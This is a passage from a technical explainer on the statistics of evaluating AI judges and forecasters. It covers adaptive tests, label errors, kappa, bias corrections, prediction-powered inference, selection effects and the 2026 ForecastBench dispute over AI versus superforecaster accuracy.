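Going by this table, choosing items well could shrink a test from 234 items to 11. An adaptive test tries to do this by choosing items one at a time. It starts with an item of medium difficulty, estimates the judge's skill from the verdict, picks the unused item that is most informative at that skill level, and repeats until the estimate is precise enough.

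When a judge picks one of two verdicts, a guess is right half the time, so the formula needs changing. The usual fix is to add a third parameter that sets a minimum for P. Hard items then provide less information, because a correct verdict may be a lucky guess.

### How much a shorter test saves

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, tried this approach on people. It can take months to learn whether a prediction was right, so they looked for short tests of reasoning and numeracy that would identify good forecasters sooner. They gave 170 people a battery of tests with 20 scores, treated each score as one item, and used a version of the two-parameter formula adapted to scores instead of right-or-wrong answers. The participants also forecast the answers to 15 questions.

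| Tests used | Time | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 103 minutes | −0.70 |
| Eight scores | 38 minutes | −0.67 |
| Six most informative per minute | 17 minutes | −0.61 |

The correlations are negative because people with higher test scores made smaller errors. The shortest set took a sixth of the time and explained about three quarters as much variance as the full set (0.61² is 0.37, against 0.49). Merkle and colleagues used the same 170 people to choose the six scores and to measure this correlation, so it may be slightly inflated. But the items behaved similarly in a second study of 1,194 people.

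Merkle and colleagues then reanalyzed the data from 146 of the original participants as if each had taken an adaptive test. The procedure gave nearly everyone the tests in a similar order, so they suggest that one fixed order might work for everyone. Most of the saving seems to have come from dropping slow or uninformative tests, and little from tailoring the sequence to each person.

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, developed a method for choosing which of an AI judge's items people should label. The aim is to estimate how well the judge's scores agree with human scores, using measures such as correlation. The method works as follows:

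1. Several other AI models score every item, which is cheap.
2. The method calculates how well the judge agrees with these models on the full set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size the team can afford to label.
4. It keeps the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the full set.
5. People label only that subset.

The researchers tested this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, taking 300 items from each set and labelling between 5 and 50 of them. The average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and reaching the same error took 32.5% fewer labels. Error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so an 18.7% reduction in error would be expected to save about 34% of the labels (0.813² ≈ 0.66), which is close to the reported figure.

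The improvement is modest in any single test. The chosen subset gave a better estimate than a random one in 53.8% of trials. The rate was about 59% with 5 labels but only about half with 50.

### What the savings assume

Metric Match works only if a subset that represents how AI models agree with one another also represents how the judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues suspect that this assumption failed on the datasets where their method did worse than random selection. It could fail, for example, if all the models shared a blind spot that people don't have. The method also gives a single estimate without a confidence interval, and the usual formulas for one don't strictly apply because the subset isn't a simple random sample.

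Adaptive tests can save items only once every item has reliable values of a and b. Estimating these values takes results from many test-takers. The slope, a, is especially hard to estimate, and *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a set of conference slides, fixes it at 1 for every item because a stable estimate would need a larger sample. Merkle and colleagues had over a thousand people in their second study. A team may have only a few dozen AI judges, many of them versions of the same few models, which makes their effective number even smaller.

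The values can also go out of date. Items that separated last year's judges may be easy for all of this year's, and every new judge would then get nearly the same score on a test built only from those items.

The theory also assumes that a judge's skill can be described by a single number. Merkle and colleagues call this assumption "surely incorrect" for people, but accept it because they want one number to predict forecasting accuracy. For AI judges, a single number could hide an important weakness. Two judges may have the same average skill even though one fails on a particular kind of item, and an adaptive test may never give that judge any items of that kind.

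Claude Haiku 4.5's errors in Zhu's test were concentrated in three of the 13 questions. Its error rate was about 11% on those three and 2.8% on the other ten. A shortened test that left out those three questions would have missed more than half of the model's errors.

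## What if the answer key is wrong or only partly labelled?

All the sample sizes so far are calculated as if the gold labels were correct. Adding items reduces sampling error but doesn't correct mistakes in the labels. A larger test with the same pattern of labelling mistakes has the same bias, and its narrower confidence interval makes the wrong result look more certain.

### Random mistakes in the labels

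Suppose a judge chooses between "good" and "bad" with a true accuracy of a, and a share e of the gold labels are wrong at random. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, and a judge that is 90% accurate scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. On 100 items, the 95% interval around 86% runs from about 79% to 93%, which includes the true 90%. On 10,000 items, it runs from 85.3% to 86.7%. Above about 290 items, a typical interval excludes the true 90%.

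Random mistakes in the answer key don't change which of two judges is expected to score higher, but they shrink the gap between their expected scores. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the number of items needed to detect it rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)². That factor is 1.23 if 5% of labels are wrong and 2.8 if 20% are.

Wrong labels distort the measured performance of monitors for rare events far more. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are bad and 1% of the labels are wrong. Then 99 of the bad cases are labelled "bad", but so are 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A perfect monitor would flag only half of the cases labelled "bad", so its measured hit rate would be 50%.

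Label mistakes also make a calibrated judge look overconfident. If 5% of labels are wrong, only 90.5% of the answers it gives a 95% chance of being good will be labelled good.

### Mistakes the judge shares with the labels

A judge scores higher if its mistakes resemble those in the labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and a judge with 90% accuracy repeats all of those mistakes. It disagrees with the labels only on the other 5% of items it gets wrong, so it scores 95%, compared with 86% if its mistakes were unrelated to the labels' mistakes.

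A worse judge can rank above a better one if it shares the labels' mistakes. A better judge, with 94% accuracy and mistakes unrelated to those in the labels, would score 89.6% on the same test. More items would only make the worse judge's lead more convincing. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes one way this can happen, in which the worse of two classifiers may have been trained on part of the test set, including its mistaken labels.

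Labels written by a model carry the same risk. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. On those 39, a judge's agreement with the labels measures how closely the judge resembles that model, as the paper acknowledges. The 15 human-scored cases are too few to measure accuracy precisely.

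### When people disagree

*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agree with each other. If every item has a right answer and people make mistakes independently, two people who agree 80% of the time are each right about 89% of the time. A perfect judge would then match one person's labels on only about 89% of items, and a judge that matched 80% would be as accurate as a person. If the items have no right answer, these accuracy figures mean little.

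Like accuracy, the percentage of agreement can be high for a judge that approves everything, if most answers are good. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that approves everything has a kappa of zero. If the judge and the labeller each approve 90% of answers, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.44. If each approved half of the answers, the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. By a common convention, a kappa above 0.6 is "substantial" agreement and one above 0.8 is "almost perfect".

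A finer rating scale doesn't always capture finer differences. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* also cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10. Compared with the human scores, its ratings fell into three distinguishable groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10.

### Second labels or new items

Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, one label per item is usually best for picking the better of two classifiers, even though the majority of several labels can be more accurate. For example, a team with money for 3,000 labels could label 3,000 items once, or label 1,000 items three times and take the majority. If each label is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time.

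Collecting three labels per item instead of one multiplies the measured gap between the judges by at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many items helps more, because it divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73. The table shows how much labelling is needed to detect a difference between 85% and 88% accuracy with 80% power, when the judges' verdicts differ on 10% of items.

| Labels per item | Accuracy of the majority label | Items | Total labels |
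|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2,420 | 2,420 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 1,380 | 4,150 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 1,110 | 5,540 |

If the team labels only the items on which the two judges differ, it needs about 90% fewer labels, but one label per item still requires the fewest. The proof covers only large budgets. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, gap and label quality, and one label per item was best every time.

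They list some exceptions, such as when unlabelled items are expensive or when the label mistakes favour the worse judge. In the example above, only the better judge is right on 6.5% of items, and only the worse judge is right on 3.5%. Suppose the labels are right 70% of the time on the first group and 95% on the second. The expected gap is then 0.4 × 6.5 − 0.9 × 3.5, or about −0.6 points, so the worse judge is expected to score higher. Using the majority of three labels per item changes the gap to +0.2 points, and using the majority of seven changes it to +1.4.

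The other exception is a team that wants to know a judge's accuracy, not just which judge is better. Labelling a random subset a second time can reveal how often the labels are wrong. If two people label 200 items, disagree on 9.5% of them, and make mistakes independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. This is because 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. A measured accuracy of 86% then implies a true accuracy of (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90 = 90%. The uncertainty in the 9.5% alone gives a range of 88% to 92% for the true accuracy.

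Majority votes and double labelling both fail when people tend to make the same mistakes. Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to find unclear instructions, and then collecting one label per item.

### Using a judge to measure another model

Most teams use a judge to evaluate another model's answers. They may have thousands of verdicts but only a few hundred human labels. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most such evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or rely on rough fixes, such as combining several prompts.

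If the team knows the judge's hit rate H on bad answers and its false-alarm rate F on good ones, it can correct the result. Let π be the true share of bad answers. The judge flags πH of all answers correctly and (1 − π)F wrongly, so the share it flags is

R = πH + (1 − π)F = F + π(H − F)

Solving for π gives

π = (R − F) / (H − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. If a judge with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 340 of 1,000 answers as bad, the uncorrected share of good answers is 66%. The corrected share of bad answers is (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 40%, so 60% are good.

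The size and direction of the bias depend on the share of the tested model's answers that are good. This judge would score a model with 90% good answers at 84%, and one with 30% at 48%. It would be right on average only for a model with exactly 75% good answers.

### An interval that covers both sets

H and F are themselves estimates from labelled answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Chungpa Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. With n answers in the test, and human labels on b other bad answers and g other good ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

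[ R(1 − R)/n + π² H(1 − H)/b + (1 − π)² F(1 − F)/g ] / (H − F)²

For the judge above, with 100 labelled answers of each kind, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00022, 0.00034 and 0.00032. Dividing their sum by 0.6² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.0 points, so the 95% interval for the share of good answers is about 50% to 70%. Three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 labelled answers, so even with unlimited test answers the interval would be plus or minus 8.4 points. An interval calculated from the raw verdicts would run from 63% to 69% and exclude the true value of 60%.

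For small samples, the researchers add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each labelled group, and about two of each verdict to the test. They simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. Their intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at all 21. Intervals from the raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies near the point where the bias disappears.

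A team that can choose how many labelled good and bad answers to collect should collect more of the kind that reduces the uncertainty most. Chungpa Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten of each. If this judge flagged 20% of the test answers, their rule would assign roughly 60 of 200 labels to bad answers and 140 to good ones.

The team might do better without the judge. Labelling 200 random answers from the test by hand would measure the 60% to within 6.8 points, compared with 9.7 points for the corrected verdicts. When a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, the correction can beat human labels alone only if that accuracy is above about 85%. At 90%, it does so when between 17% and 83% of a model's answers are good. None of the seven judges that the researchers tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini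 was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses the human labels only to estimate how the judge errs. If the labelled answers are a random sample from the test, they also measure the model directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) introduced a method that uses the labels for both purposes.

Suppose people label 100 of 1,000 answers, chosen at random:

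1. The judge approves 66% of the 900 unlabelled answers.
2. On the 100 labelled answers, the judge approves 68 and people approve 61, so the average human-minus-judge gap is −7 points.
3. Adding the gap to the judge's average gives 66% − 7% = 59%.

Averaging the judge's verdicts over all 1,000 answers in the first step would give 59.2%. Either way, the judge's bias cancels on average, because it raises the judge's average and lowers the gap by the same amount. The estimate's variance is the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by the number of unlabelled answers, plus the variance of the gaps divided by the number of labelled ones. The gaps vary little if the judge usually agrees with people.

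With a poor judge, this estimate can be worse than the human labels alone. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's scores by a weight λ, which gives

human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

The judge approved slightly more of the labelled answers than of the rest, which suggests that the labelled answers were slightly better, so the formula lowers the human average of 61%. A weight sets how much of this correction to apply: at 0 the judge's scores have no effect, and at 1 the estimate is the 59% above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. The best weight is the covariance between human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores, reduced slightly when a large share of the answers have labels. For a judge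 with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the best weight is 0.58, which gives an estimate of 59.8%.

Here are the methods side by side for that judge, with 1,000 verdicts on unlabelled answers, 200 human labels and a true share of 60% good answers:

| Method | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 2.9 points, around a figure that is 6 points too high |
| Correction for hit and false-alarm rates | 9.7 points |
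| Human labels alone | 6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 5.6 points |

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same population as the test. Suppose the labels come from an older batch in which 75% of answers were good, but only 50% of the new ones are. The average gap between this judge's verdicts and the old labels is zero, so the method (with a weight of 1) makes no correction and reports the judge's raw 60% for the new batch. Correcting for hit and false-alarm rates gives the right 50%, provided those rates haven't changed, but they may well have if the new answers are harder to judge.

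### How many labels a judge is worth

With the best weight, n human labels among N answers are worth

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. If ρ² is 0.4 and people label 100 of 1,000 answers, this is 100/(1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 100/0.64, or about 156.

| ρ² | Worth of 100 labels, 1,000 answers | Worth of 100 labels, unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|
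| 0.2 | 122 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 156 | 167 |
| 0.6 | 217 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 357 | 500 |

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Even a judge at 0.4 can save little human labelling. With 30 human labels and 300 answers, it adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

The last column of the table is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the number of labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can do better using only right-or-wrong verdicts and a random sample of labels. It also proves that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model under test is right. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels, which limits how much an older model can help to grade a newer and better one.

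The gain is often much smaller than that. Suppose a model gives good answers 90% of the time, and the judge misses half of the bad ones and wrongly flags an equal number of good ones. The judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, but ρ² is only about 0.2, so 100 labels are worth at most about 125.

In tests on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and MT-Bench (a set of chatbot tasks), the researchers found gains above twofold only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. The twofold limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

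### Why high agreement does not protect a comparison

A team comparing two models may still need the correction even when its judge agrees strongly with human labellers, because the agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes favour one model. Suppose two models are equally good and the judge is right about 95% of each model's answers. If all its mistakes help one model and hurt the other, their measured scores will differ by 10 points. Dorner and colleagues show that, in general, an agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction in a model's score.

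In one realistic case, a model's answers serve as the answer key for better models. Whenever a better model correctly answers a question that the key has wrong, it is marked wrong. If each question has two possible answers and the better models are right wherever the key is right, the ranking is exactly reversed. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU correctly, as the key for the ten best models on a leaderboard, the order changed a great deal.

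Adding test items makes it more likely that a judge's bias will be mistaken for a real difference between models. Suppose the bias creates a 3-point gap between two equal models that each have about 60% good answers. An ordinary test would show a significant difference about 28% of the time with 1,000 separate answers per model, and 99% of the time with 10,000.

Arawjo simulated many kinds of biased judge and counted how often ordinary tests on their raw scores found differences that didn't exist. For ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. This held for several agreement measures, including a version of kappa that penalizes disagreements by the square of their size. This is probably because low random noise makes a judge agree well with people but also makes any small, consistent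 bias easier for a test to detect. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the false-positive rate fell as kappa rose, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Tests corrected by prediction-powered inference had false-positive rates close to 5%.

One of Arawjo's examples uses 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay and found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Six AI judges then scored the essays, and their average had a kappa of 0.66 with the human scores on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The raw judge scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), largely because the judges overrated essays on one topic, "Being busy". After correction, p was 0.31. Across 300 random samples of labelled essays, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

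Bias can hide a real difference too. In a simulated example, new writing rules improved a model's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge preferred long answers. The difference in raw scores was −0.08 points. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. But a correction with so few labels is unreliable, and it detected the improvement in only about 63% of repeated simulations.

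For the correction to work, people have to label a random sample of items, and a comparison on shared items needs labels for both models on the same items. The team also has to tune the judge on separate data. If it adjusts the judge's prompt after looking at disagreements on the labelled items, the judge will agree with those labels more than with new ones, and the correction will be too small.

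### Too few labels

The best weight must also be estimated from the labelled items, and a handful of labels gives a poor estimate. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tested this on more than 50,000 answers from several language models, which people had marked as refusals or not. They repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled answers, then estimated how often a model refused. Compared with using human labels alone, the standard method with an estimated weight cut the average error by about 30% for some models but increased it by as much as 20% for others.

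The researchers suspect that the method fails when the judge gives nearly every answer the same verdict. The variance of the judge's verdicts is the denominator of the weight, so when that variance is small, a chance error in the covariance changes the weight a lot. If the judge marks 5% of answers as refusals, a sample of 20 will contain one such answer on average, and the weight will depend almost entirely on how people labelled it.

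Their simplest remedy is to add a constant to the denominator, which pulls the weight towards zero. Where the standard method did worse than human labels alone, this version did about 10% better than human labels alone. The improvement was greatest at around 20 labels, and with larger samples the two methods gave nearly the same results.

Arawjo's software also reduces the weight when there are few labels. It reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or condition.

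If a judge matches all 30 human labels in a small sample, every gap between them is zero, so the correction treats the judge as flawless. By the rule of three, though, the judge could still disagree with people on up to about 10% of answers. For right-or-wrong verdicts, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items for each model or condition, one a false alarm and the other a miss, and disclosing them in the results.

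## What changes when the best of many judges is picked?

The sample sizes so far assume that a team chose its judge before seeing any results. But teams often try many judges on the same test and keep the one with the highest score. That judge is probably both more skilled and luckier than most, so its score is likely too high.

Suppose 20 judges each decide 50 items by flipping a coin. Each is expected to score 50%, but the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. A single guesser gets 32 or more right only 3.2% of the time, so a score that high would count as significant. Among 20 guessers, at least one scores that high 48% of the time.

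If k equally good judges make unrelated mistakes, the best score exceeds their true accuracy by about c standard errors, where c is the average of the highest of k random draws from a standard bell curve. This average is 1.16 for 5 judges, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Judges, all guessing | Best score on 50 items | Best score on 200 items | Best score on 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
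| 5 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% | 53% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 61% | 55% |

Quadrupling the number of test items halves the excess. Increasing the number of candidate judges from 20 to 1,000 makes it only about three quarters larger.

Real judges usually make some of the same mistakes, so an easy set of items raises all their scores together, which doesn't affect who wins. If equally good judges' per-item scores have a correlation of r, the winner's excess is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. The two judges compared earlier had a correlation of 0.58, which would make the excess about two thirds as large.

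### When some judges really are better

Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 judges average 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of them will have a true accuracy of about 85.6%, but another judge will often score highest on the test.

| Items | Winner's average score | Winner's average true accuracy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.3% | 83.4% | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 2.1 points |
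| 1,600 | 85.9% | 85.3% | 0.6 points |

With 100 items, the team gets a judge about 3 points better than one picked at random, but the scores make it look 9 points better.

Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each score towards the average. With 100 items, the standard error is 4 points, so the variance of the measured scores is 3² + 4² = 25. Real differences between judges account for 9 of the 25, or 36%. The best estimate of a judge's accuracy is therefore the average plus 36% of the judge's measured lead over it, so 89.3% shrinks to 83.4%. A team can estimate the variance from real differences, 9 in this case, by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the measured scores, but the estimate is rough with only a few judges.

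Shrinkage can also change the judges' ranking when they took tests of different sizes. A score of 95% on 20 items shrinks to 81.5%, while 86% on 400 items shrinks to 84.2%.

### Prompts and thresholds tuned on the test items

Choosing among 20 wordings of one judge's prompt is also choosing among 20 candidates. Suppose every wording has a true accuracy of 80%, and results from different wordings have a correlation of 0.75. On 100 items, the highest-scoring wording will still score about 84%.

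Choosing a monitor's threshold on the test cases has a similar effect. Suppose a monitor gives random suspicion scores to 50 bad and 50 harmless cases. If the testers pick the threshold with the highest accuracy on those cases, the monitor will average about 56% accuracy.

A fresh set of items solves both problems. The team chooses the judge, prompt and threshold on one set, then measures the final choice on a held-out set. The luck that helped the winner on the first set doesn't carry over, so the ordinary formulas apply again. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within 5 points still takes about 250 items, however many candidates the team tried. But if the team tries another prompt because the result was disappointing, the held-out set has become part of the selection, and the next claim needs new items.

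### A tournament that the best forecasters never win

When judges state probabilities, the winner may be far from the best judge. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 yes-or-no questions, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. Each contestant had a fixed error, and these errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. On each question, a contestant stated the true probability plus or minus that error, with each direction equally likely. The contestant with the lowest total squared error won.

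In contests between two people, the more accurate contestant usually won. A contestant with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. When all 300 competed at once, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The reason is easiest to see if every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster then scores exactly 25 on 100 questions, whatever the outcomes. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26 with a standard deviation of 1, and so has the same 16% chance of finishing ahead of the perfect forecaster as in MacKay's example. With 300 contestants, the luckiest will typically win with a score of about 23.4.

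| Rank in accuracy | Error | Expected score | Standard deviation | Chance of scoring below 23.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 point | 25.01 | 0.1 | none |
| 50th | 5 points | 25.25 | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 100th | 10 points | 26 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 200th | 20 points | 29 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 300th | 30 points | 34 | 3 | 0.02% |

The best forecasters all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so they behave like a single entrant. Mid-ranked forecasters are worse on average but differ enough from one another for one of them to be very lucky. One hundred questions are too few to average out that luck. Even with 1,600 questions, the most likely winner in this simplified case would be around the 25th most accurate forecaster.

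Aldous found that the effect weakens if nobody is close to perfect. When the smallest error was 5, 10 or 15 points instead of 0, the better contestants soon became the most likely winners, though they won less often than one might expect. The most accurate contestant also has a comparatively good chance of winning if everyone overestimates. If half overestimate and half underestimate, one of the most accurate will probably win when events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, but otherwise a biased contestant may win by luck.

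The simulation also assumes that contestants' errors are unrelated, which Aldous considers its more serious flaw. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so there are fewer independent chances for someone to win by luck. This may partly explain why good forecasters stay good from season to season.

The paradox doesn't arise with judges whose verdicts are either right or wrong, because a wrong verdict always loses a point. Stating 40% or 60% when the true probability is 50%, by contrast, helps about as often as it hurts. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated, the most accurate judge is the most likely to win, although its chance may be small when it has many rivals.

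Besides encouraging people to gamble on first place, rankings can encourage them to skip hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that this happens when the ranking uses the average Brier score. To improve that score, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should answer only questions with a true probability below 10% or above 90%, even if they know every probability exactly. A ranking of AI judges has the same weakness if each judge can decline items.

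### Correcting for many comparisons

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Each of the 20 guessers would then need to get 36 instead of 32 of the 50 items right to count as skilled.

The correction adds fewer items than one might expect. Suppose a team's current judge is 85% accurate, and the team wants to detect any candidate that is 88% accurate. As before, exactly one of the two judges is right on 10% of items, and the test is two-sided with 80% power. The correction replaces the 1.96 in the formula with a larger number.

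| Comparisons | Replaces 1.96 | Shared items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 860 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1,470 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1,650 |
| 190 (every pair among 20 judges) | 3.65 | 2,220 |
| 527 | 3.90 | 2,480 |

Twenty comparisons need about twice as many items as one. A team could instead pick the best candidate on a first set and test only that one on 860 fresh items. This uses fewer items in total if the first set has fewer than about 790, but that set would still have to be large enough to find a candidate that really is 3 points better.

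Bonferroni is strict when many of the differences are real. The usual alternative, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive findings that are false. With m comparisons, testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is at most 5%/m times its position in the list. They count that result and all those before it as positive. Suppose the smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so three results pass. Only the first would pass Bonferroni.

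### The ForecastBench dispute

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It tested whether leading AI entries were less accurate than the superforecasters and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is statistically significant, but as with the Metaculus tournaments, that doesn't show that the AI entries and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

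The institute also reported that Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It cautioned that the extrapolation from the superforecasters' 2024 predictions gets less reliable with time, that rankings could shift as more questions resolved, and that many confidence intervals overlapped. It considered the results more consistent with AI systems matching the superforecasters than with AI systems beating them.

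Early leads on this benchmark had faded before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only questions built from datasets. Good Judgment noted that only one still ranked above them in April, after more questions had resolved. Some fading is expected when people pick the top entries from a long list.

*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July report, objects that the human forecasters worked mostly alone and did little updating, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions.

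Its evidence that superforecasters still have an edge is weaker. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. It also cites a September 2025 rate cut that superforecasters gave a 100% chance when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. On one question, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064.

The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, and still cited the July report for ForecastBench.

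### 527 entrants and no proven winner

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, examines whether anyone on the same benchmark beat the market. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of market questions by subtracting the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's, so an adjusted score below zero means that the forecaster did better than the market. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to get a confidence interval.

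With the false discovery rate held to 5%, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better. Without a correction, two were better:

| Entry | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Luck could easily produce two such results. 90 entries remained after excluding the 437 that were clearly worse than the market, and about two of those 90 would look significantly better by chance even if none had a real edge. The smallest p-value would have had to be below about 0.0001 to survive the correction. Dominus says that 2,000 resamples are too few to assess Bonferroni, but Bonferroni is the stricter of the two corrections, so it could not have added any winners.

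Dominus argues that these two results can fairly be read without correction, because other people had already singled out both entries. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for topping the leaderboard and the later test probably used many of the same questions.

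The market price used in this test was also harder to beat than the one entrants saw. Dominus describes it as the price they saw, but the adjustment uses the price from ten days later, when forecasts were due. On questions with both prices, the later one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier one 0.0843. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they saw. Crediting Cassi's system with the average difference would put it about 3.3 standard errors ahead, still short of the 3.7 that the Bonferroni correction requires.

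The analysis also helps assess Good Judgment's complaint that top systems may be copying the market. Dominus calculates that copying the price shown would score 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point index, and copying the later price would score 72.3. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. So copying alone probably doesn't explain Cassi's score, though the system may have started from the price, as some superforecasters did.

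The comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters rests on very little human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Cassi's system leads them by 0.0047, but their adjusted score has a standard error of about 0.0086, nearly twice that lead. Even if the system's score were known exactly, confirming a lead that small with 80% power would take roughly 1,500 resolved questions with superforecaster forecasts.

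### Bands instead of ranks

A leaderboard could avoid much of this trouble by grouping entries that the data can't separate. One simple method is to put a judge in the top band unless the leader's score is significantly higher after correcting for multiple comparisons. With 20 judges there are 190 pairs, so a gap has to exceed 3.65 standard errors to count as significant. If exactly one judge in each pair is right on 10% of items, the top band on 100 items includes every judge within about 11.5 points of the leader. On 1,600 items, the band narrows to about 3 points.

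A more formal version is the model confidence set, a group of models that contains the best one with a stated probability. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) develops a version that stays valid as results arrive, and applies it to forecasts of covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

### Stopping when the result looks good

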